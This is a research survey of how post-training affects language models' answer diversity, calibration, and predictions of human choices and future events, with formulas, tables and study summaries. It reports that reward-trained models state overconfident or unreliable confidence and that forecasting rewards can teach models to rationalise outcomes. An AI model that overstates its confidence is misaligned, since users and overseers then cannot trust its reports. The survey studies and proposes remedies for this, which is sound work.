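Models seem to narrow in similar ways, so a user may not recover much variety by asking several. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Across their open-ended prompts, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average.

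A re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), disputes much of this. It found one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, both in its own samples and in the original data. It also criticises the baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers about time will look alike by that standard. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent already exceeded the original study's threshold for convergence. The re-analysis leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

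Models may write alike because they share training text, so similarity between them would not show that RLHF caused it. For example, in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pairing of the name Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. A model can learn a cliché like this by imitation, without any reward.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

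Preference training can itself make a model's answers more alike. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that raters show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* explains that collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would capture this one too.

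The formula for the optimum shows why even a slight bias matters. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reward differs between them only by a term a log old(y), where a is the strength of the taste for familiar text. The new probabilities are then proportional to

old(y)^(1 + a/β)

If the old probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 and a is five times β, the odds in favour of the more familiar joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11, giving it 92 per cent of the probability. Equal rewards would have kept the odds at 1.5. When two answers are otherwise equal, typicality bias always favours the one that was already more common.

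Zhang and colleagues also proposed verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the method for collecting varied training data.

The method works because post-trained models can often describe a spread of answers that they no longer produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, one choice per request. More than 94 per cent of the requests produced the same option. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities during sampling, helped little. The gap between the leading option and its rivals could exceed 14 nats, or odds of more than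 a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

Studies disagree about how much variety prompting can restore. *Artificial Hivemind* and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* both conclude that the problem needs changes in training. But the Olmo study's main attempt to recover variety without retraining was to suppress the model's written reasoning, which had almost no effect. The hivemind re-analysis found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety. A prompt can therefore recover some variety, although a varied list of answers may not match real-world frequencies.

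Other remedies change the training data or the objective. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several, including Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid answers to the same request, and DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when choosing preference data.

### Narrowing on purpose

Defenders of post-training reply that a narrower model may be what the developers wanted. A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. The Olmo researchers accounted for this by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss in variety remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. This supports the defenders' reply for some code. The reply is much weaker for mathematics, where 57 to 64 per cent of the loss remained, and for a test of following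 precise instructions, where 83 per cent did.

Creative writing is harder to judge. The Think and Instruct models' responses to story prompts were about 63 per cent less varied than the base model's, yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories more than 97 per cent of the time. The post-trained models are the better choice for someone who wants one good story, but may not be for someone who wants a hundred different ones.

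Nor does higher perplexity prove that a model has lost knowledge. The Qwen3-0.6B researchers added random changes to the base model's weights, matched in size to the changes made by post-training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.1 to 33.1, well short of the post-trained model's 50.1. But the randomly altered model solved only 4 to 6 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 59.5 per cent for the base model and 64.5 per cent for the post-trained one. The model with the worst perplexity was the best at mathematics. (The base model answered after eight worked examples and the post-trained model in its usual chat format, so the last two scores are not strictly comparable.)

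Some uses, however, depend on the probabilities themselves. Psychologists use them to study reading, because people tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models were often worse than base models at simulating this behaviour. Prompts that reflected particular theories of language helped, but the results were still worse than those of small base models.

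## Whether confidence still matches accuracy

A language model's probabilities can also help people decide how far to trust its answers. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.55, a careful user might accept the first and check the second. That makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.95 are right about 95 per cent of the time. Perplexity doesn't measure calibration, so whether RLHF harms it is a separate question.

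### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all answers) × | share right − average confidence |

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require grouping the answers. Lower values are better for both measures.

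Calibration is different from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
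|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 on five (4 right), 0.4 on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95 on six (all right), 0.85 on four (all wrong) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which four answers are wrong. Model C is badly overconfident about its errors, with an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Yet anyone who had seen its record could reject every answer with confidence below 0.9 and make no mistakes. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and Model B does best on it.

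The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can use the probability the model assigns to the token for each option's letter. For open questions, they can sample many answers and take the share that agree. They can also ask the model how sure it is and use the number or phrase it writes.

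### GPT-4 and a simple repair

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training. OpenAI did not report results for each stage of post-training, so the plots don't show how much of the change came from RLHF.

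A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar problem. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), mainly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, as long as the questions listed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. As "a quick experiment", they also examined a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests.

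A temperature T divides every log probability by T, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With two options, this divides the log odds by T. If the RLHF model gives an answer a probability of 0.98, the calculation is

old odds = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

new odds = 49^(1/2.5) = 4.74

new confidence = 4.74 / 5.74 = 0.83

If answers given with this confidence are right 83 per cent of the time, the model is now calibrated. The repair doesn't change which option the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. On two-option questions, it also keeps the answers in the same order from most to least confident, so AUROC doesn't change.

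A higher temperature fully restores the original probabilities when training has raised them all to the same power. Raters' preference for familiar text can raise the probabilities of otherwise equal answers to the power 1 + a/β, which a temperature of 1 + a/β reverses. Other rewards change the probabilities in ways that no temperature can reverse. If training turns a 60 per cent chance for one of two answers into a 30 per cent chance, a higher temperature only moves it closer to 50. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways like this. In their own model, though, RLHF seems mostly to have exaggerated the base model's confidence and left the information behind it intact.

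### Why text prediction produces calibration

Base models are well calibrated even though they aren't directly trained to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to log loss. Suppose a base model puts 70 per cent of its probability on answers that all mean "Paris", but in cases like this the favoured answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Moving ten points of probability to the other answers would lower the average loss by about 0.02 nats per question. If the model can easily learn this correction, it should already have done so during a long training run.

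They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that real training finds all the easy corrections, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. They also argue that the correction is easy only when the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when it is a mathematics problem that takes a page of working. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration in models trained on a reward, since they no longer minimise log loss.

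Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including small ones, were well calibrated, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

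Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many sampled answers differed from it. Written reasoning can thus worsen calibration without any RLHF. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with a chatbot that reasons first would confuse the effect of RLHF with the effect of written reasoning.

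A simple example shows why a reward for right answers would cause overconfidence. Suppose that, over many similar questions, a model's favoured answer is right 60 per cent of the time and its only alternative is right the other 40 per cent. A calibrated model gives the favoured answer in 60 per cent of its samples, so the chance that any one sample is right is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent. A model that always gives the favoured answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so it gets more reward. But all its samples now agree, so its implied confidence is 100 per cent while its accuracy is only 60 per cent, and its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.4.

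### Instruction tuning or preference training

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that most of the damage to calibration occurred before RLHF. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca version, and measured ECE on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca did more damage than the more varied OpenAssistant data. Three passes through the RLHF training data added no significant damage.

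This is compatible with what Kadavath and colleagues found, because they compared an RLHF model with a base model, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared one with a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged. Zhu and colleagues also used a light form of RLHF. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, and which limited the harm to calibration in their own SFT experiments. Their reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers to Alpaca's instructions, so RLHF trained the model on much the same material as the earlier fine-tuning. Their result therefore doesn't show that heavier preference training would be harmless.

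Nakkiran and colleagues also compared training stages, but found the opposite. They tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. This fits their theory, since SFT keeps the log loss and DPO does not. However, log loss protects calibration only on text similar to the training data, and a model can overfit a small dataset. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its calibration then quickly worsened. The harm SFT does to calibration probably depends on the examples and the length of training, as does its effect on the variety of answers.

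### Confidence in words

Most people who use a chatbot never see its token probabilities, so the confidence it states matters more to them. In an early study from 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report less favourable results in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their post-trained versions on MMLU. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the usual markers for user and assistant turns, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. The table gives the average ECE across the six pairs.

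| Source of confidence | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an option | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training caused most of the decline on every measure, and the chat format added a little. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 per cent, but overconfidence outweighed that gain, and the Brier score for the option letters worsened from 0.15 to 0.23.

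The high figures for stated confidence partly measure how readily a model agrees with whatever it sees. For every measure except the first, the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and three of the four were always wrong, so a model that expressed complete confidence in every option would score 0.75. The figures still show that asking for a percentage does not reliably fix poor calibration, though they don't contradict Tian and colleagues, who used different tests and commercial models.

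Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Placing it in the assistant's turn raised average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, and raised the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's. The chat format provides one by labelling who wrote each turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest a fix that requires no training, which is to copy a model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence.

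These findings don't establish why the models favour their own answers. Reward models may contribute, because they tend to score confident wording highly whether or not the answer is correct.

### Averaging the weights

A temperature changes a model's confidence but can't improve its answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to improve both by mixing the weights from before and after post-training. In its simplest form, the method is

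mixed weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × post-trained weights

A λ of 0 gives the base model and a λ of 1 gives the post-trained one. The main results come from a variant that moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Neither version requires further training.

The paper set out to fix a large loss of calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, post-training raised the ECE of all seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models listed in the paper, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. Gemma-3-12B's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent without a matching gain in accuracy.

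Mixing the two models recovered much of the lost calibration, and some mixtures were more accurate than either original model. The table shows two examples for Llama-3.1-8B. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Mixture's accuracy | Post-trained ECE | Mixture's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (λ = 0.9) | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
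| GPQA (λ = 0.7) | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

In the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best mixture beat the post-trained version by more than 4 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. For larger models, the best λ on MMLU-Pro and GPQA settled around 0.4 to 0.5. Small gains such as the 0.3 points on BBH could be chance, since the best of several mixtures tends to look good on the test used to choose it. The improvement in ECE is too large to explain that way. If a model can become better calibrated and more accurate at once, greater accuracy doesn't have to come with overconfidence.

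The mixed model follows instructions less well as λ falls, and Hu and colleagues found that it also becomes more toxic. They advise careful safety testing before anyone uses such a model. Mixing also requires both sets of weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model neglects every answer except the preferred one. It recommends further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field, and uses bounds on expected calibration error (ECE) to distinguish models that such training can calibrate from those it can't.

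Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, reword the question instead of changing the model. A model may give quite different answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" If so, repeated samples from one wording will understate its uncertainty. Asking six paraphrases once each predicted the model's errors better than asking one version six times. Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measured AUROC, which does not penalize overconfidence. The overconfident Model C in the first table would get a perfect score on it.

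### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state its confidence accurately, if the reward takes that confidence into account. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't do this. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p whether the model adds "I'm certain" or "I'm guessing", so its stated confidence can become inaccurate during training.

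Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

Averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward. For an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, 0.40 if it states 1.0, and 0.45 if it states 0.5. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

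Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with an accurate stated confidence of 70 per cent would average −0.21. Replacing the Brier term with log loss also fails. An answer with an accurate stated confidence of 50 per cent would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is still worse than the 0 earned by nonsense with a confidence of 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

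Damani and colleagues tested the method on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, with no KL penalty. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

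| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also did better than training a second model to judge the first one's answers. On the other tests, its expected calibration error (ECE) was the lowest in the table but still high, at 0.21. There, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

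According to the paper, ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration", but its table supports this only for the tests outside HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right, but its self-assessment hardly improved. Its ECE matched its error rate on both HotpotQA (37 per cent) and the other tests (46 per cent), and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that reported complete confidence in every answer would produce the same figures.

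The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. When Damani and colleagues asked the Qwen2.5-7B base model to state its confidence on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.53. Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.06 for the same model on MMLU-Pro, using its token probabilities. The tests differ, but a gap this large suggests that pretraining gives a model well-calibrated probabilities without the ability to report them. Post-training most clearly damages the probabilities, and accurate reports may need separate training.

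Prompting helped far less than training. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis. On mathematics, the Brier term reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A short round of SFT beforehand lowered ECE further, to 0.08, but cut accuracy on non-mathematical tests from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

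Evidence on other reasoning models is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite work in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, and a study in which reasoning training often made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. But they also cite two studies in which reasoning models became better calibrated by reflecting on their own answers.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) argues that training a model to state its confidence as a number may improve only the stated number. It reports that after such training, stated confidence still varied between answers with the same meaning. Its method instead rewards a model for calibration across the meanings of its sampled answers, a measure on which Nakkiran and colleagues found base models reliable. Across three model families, this cut the average ECE on four datasets by up to 57 per cent compared with the base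 model, and by up to 45 per cent compared with methods that train stated confidence.

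## Predicting people and events

Calibration concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, but people also use language models to predict what others will choose and which events will happen. The best prediction may be that someone will make a bad decision. If 40 per cent of people turn down an offer that would benefit them, an accurate model gives refusal a probability of 0.4, even though a good adviser would recommend accepting.

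### Repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict human choices before and after post-training. They took 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

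- bargaining, in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round (1,788 decisions)
- persuasion, in which a seller describes a product of uncertain quality and a buyer decides whether to buy, over 20 rounds (3,180)
- negotiation over the price of a single item (1,182)
- the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, two standard games of cooperation and coordination, over ten rounds each (3,900)

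The opponents were all language models or strategies taken from one, though no player knew this for certain.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far, and ended the prompt where the player's answer would go. They then read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" had 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. The models didn't have to write anything, so a base model's tendency to ramble didn't put it at a disadvantage.

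The researchers calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. In each kind of game, the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the permitted answers, or if both correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The result was the opposite on two simpler tasks in the same table.

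| Task | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The ratio of 9.7 to 1 depends partly on which pairs the researchers left out. With every pair included, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100. A count of wins also doesn't show how large the differences were. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

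Some of the bargaining results were worse than a loss of precision. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, but the post-trained version had one of −0.27, which means it tended to give a higher chance of acceptance to the offers people refused than to the ones they accepted. Raising the temperature couldn't fix this, because it would leave the offers ranked in the same order.

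Prompt format explains part of the gap. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received the same text with their usual chat markers. The base models' advantage fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and was 5.3 to 1 when both received chat markers. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation, including a request to predict what a participant had decided and a description of a selfish player. Base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons across these wordings.

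### Where post-trained models predict better

The one-shot games came from a collection of 2,416, with about 93,000 human decisions. They are structured like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but people play each one only once. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 overall and led in all 12 types of game. The lotteries were 1,001 choices between two gambles, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80 per cent chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models won by 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries.

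A similar reversal appeared within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round on, they won 4 and lost 82. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though margins that small could be chance.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts a model's predictions from how people do act towards how they ought to act. If it had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse everywhere. Actual and ideal behaviour are often close in a simple choice, but over many rounds of a game people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them. A model trained on answers that raters approve of may give such behaviour too little probability.

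They support this by comparing people's choices and models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. Models' predictions correlated with it at an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. Post-training had therefore moved predictions towards the equilibrium, in games where the equilibrium describes people fairly well.

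But "how people ought to act" could mean either equilibrium play, which is self-interested and requires betraying the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, or the cooperation and fairness that raters are assumed to favour. The study measures a shift towards equilibrium play in one-shot games, but it explains the failures in repeated games by raters' preference for cooperation and fairness, which it doesn't measure. Shapira and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that one-shot games are common in textbooks and post-training reinforces textbook answers. Like most of the perplexity comparisons, the study can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from that of preference training.

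### Two hundred thousand participants

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The experiments cover memory, language, moral judgement, learning from rewards and other topics. The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions by measuring each model's log loss on the participants' responses.

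The base model did better in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention even 0.2 is a small effect, so the gap is notable mainly for its consistency.

The gap has grown in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving over the same period, so post-training now causes a larger loss from a higher baseline. These results come from a single developer, and they don't show which change to the training was responsible.

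Overconfidence may explain some of the gap between post-trained models and their base models, but it can't explain all of it. Log loss penalises overconfidence heavily, but exaggerating the probabilities wouldn't change which option a model rated most likely. Binz and colleagues checked experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models predicted a smaller share of human choices correctly, so they must often have rated a different option most likely than their base models did. Chat format doesn't explain the gap, because the main results used plain text, which gave better predictions even for post-trained models.

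The two studies disagree about simple choices. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area they examined, including economic games and risky choices. Their dataset, Psych-201, includes data from the same study of one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. The measures may explain the difference, since log loss penalizes overconfidence much more than correlation does. The format of the data may also matter. A Psych-201 transcript covers a participant's whole session, so after the first few decisions a model can learn from that person's earlier choices, even when the games are unconnected. Base models may be better at using those earlier choices, though neither study tested this. Such an advantage would also fit their sudden lead in the second round of bargaining.

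Describing the participant in the prompt did not help much. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, the effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02.

### A model trained on human choices

Training directly on people's choices helped far more. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. It predicted people better on experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The true effect is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5, and is very unlikely to be zero.

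Centaur's predictions of people probably improved because its training rewarded the same thing as the test. It had to give a high probability to whatever the participant answered, right or wrong, so it could learn which mistakes are common and how people change their minds after a loss. A chatbot instead learns to give the correct answer to a logic puzzle. Since both had further training after the base model, further training can't be harmful in itself, and its effect must depend on what it rewards.

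Centaur learned from examples of human behaviour, not from a reward, so it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning is harmful. Forecasting researchers have run a better test by applying reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate prediction.

### Learning from events that have happened

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Once the outcome is known, a program can score any forecast of it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 prediction-market questions, and later on another 100,000 synthetic ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned in writing and stated a probability. Its reward was the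 negative of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The researchers then tested the model on 1,265 later questions. They gave any missing forecast a Brier score of 0.25, the same score as always answering 50 per cent.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
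| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO and ReMax each improved both accuracy and calibration. The combined ReMax forecasts beat those of o1, a much larger reasoning model, but the market's forecasts were still much better than any of the models'.

Later studies let the model find its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. The paper's Brier score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it is higher than a score that counts only one outcome. Giving every outcome equal probability scores 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. The outcome the model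 rated most likely was correct for 50.5 per cent of events after training, up from 41.6 per cent.

Ye and colleagues also tested where the gain came from by giving one version of the model the articles found by the other. With the same articles, the trained model's forecasts beat the untrained model's by about 0.06. Articles found by the trained model improved either version's forecasts by only about 0.015. Most of the gain therefore came from the trained model being better at turning evidence into probabilities. *Reaching the frontier of AI forecasting with reinforcement learning* (Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that training helped more when the model had evidence. According to the summary in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), training added 7 points to the model's score when it had research material and 3 when it had none.

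Training on questions about past events can reveal the answers to the model. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because repetition taught it the outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions automatically from news articles and found that over 40 per cent of those they had selected contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by using roughly 2,000 new questions a day about future events and rewarding the model only after those events are over.

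Single outcomes are also noisy. A careless forecast of 90 per cent gets a good reward whenever the event happens, which reinforces the reasoning behind it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that such rewards can teach a model to rationalise outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes rewarding the model for matching the market price instead. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained this way on 512 questions, beat the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 when all had only a few paragraphs of information. The price is less noisy than the outcome, but a model that learns from it will also learn the market's mistakes.

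### Changing the reward

Chandak and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the reward matters. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on about 50,000 questions with short written answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave an answer and a confidence q. The researchers compared three rewards, in which c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

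accuracy only: c

with a Brier term: c − (q − c)²

with extra weight on accuracy: 2c − (q − c)²

With the accuracy-only reward, the model's confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by reporting zero confidence in every answer. The second reward, which Damani and colleagues also used, improved both accuracy and calibration. But the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time, with confidence near 0.

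The second reward gives the model little reason to guess when it is unsure. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states exactly that confidence, the reward averages p². A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown", and stating a confidence of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would reduce that average to 0. The third reward averages p + p², or 0.11 for the same guess. With it, "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers, accuracy rose further and calibration didn't get worse.

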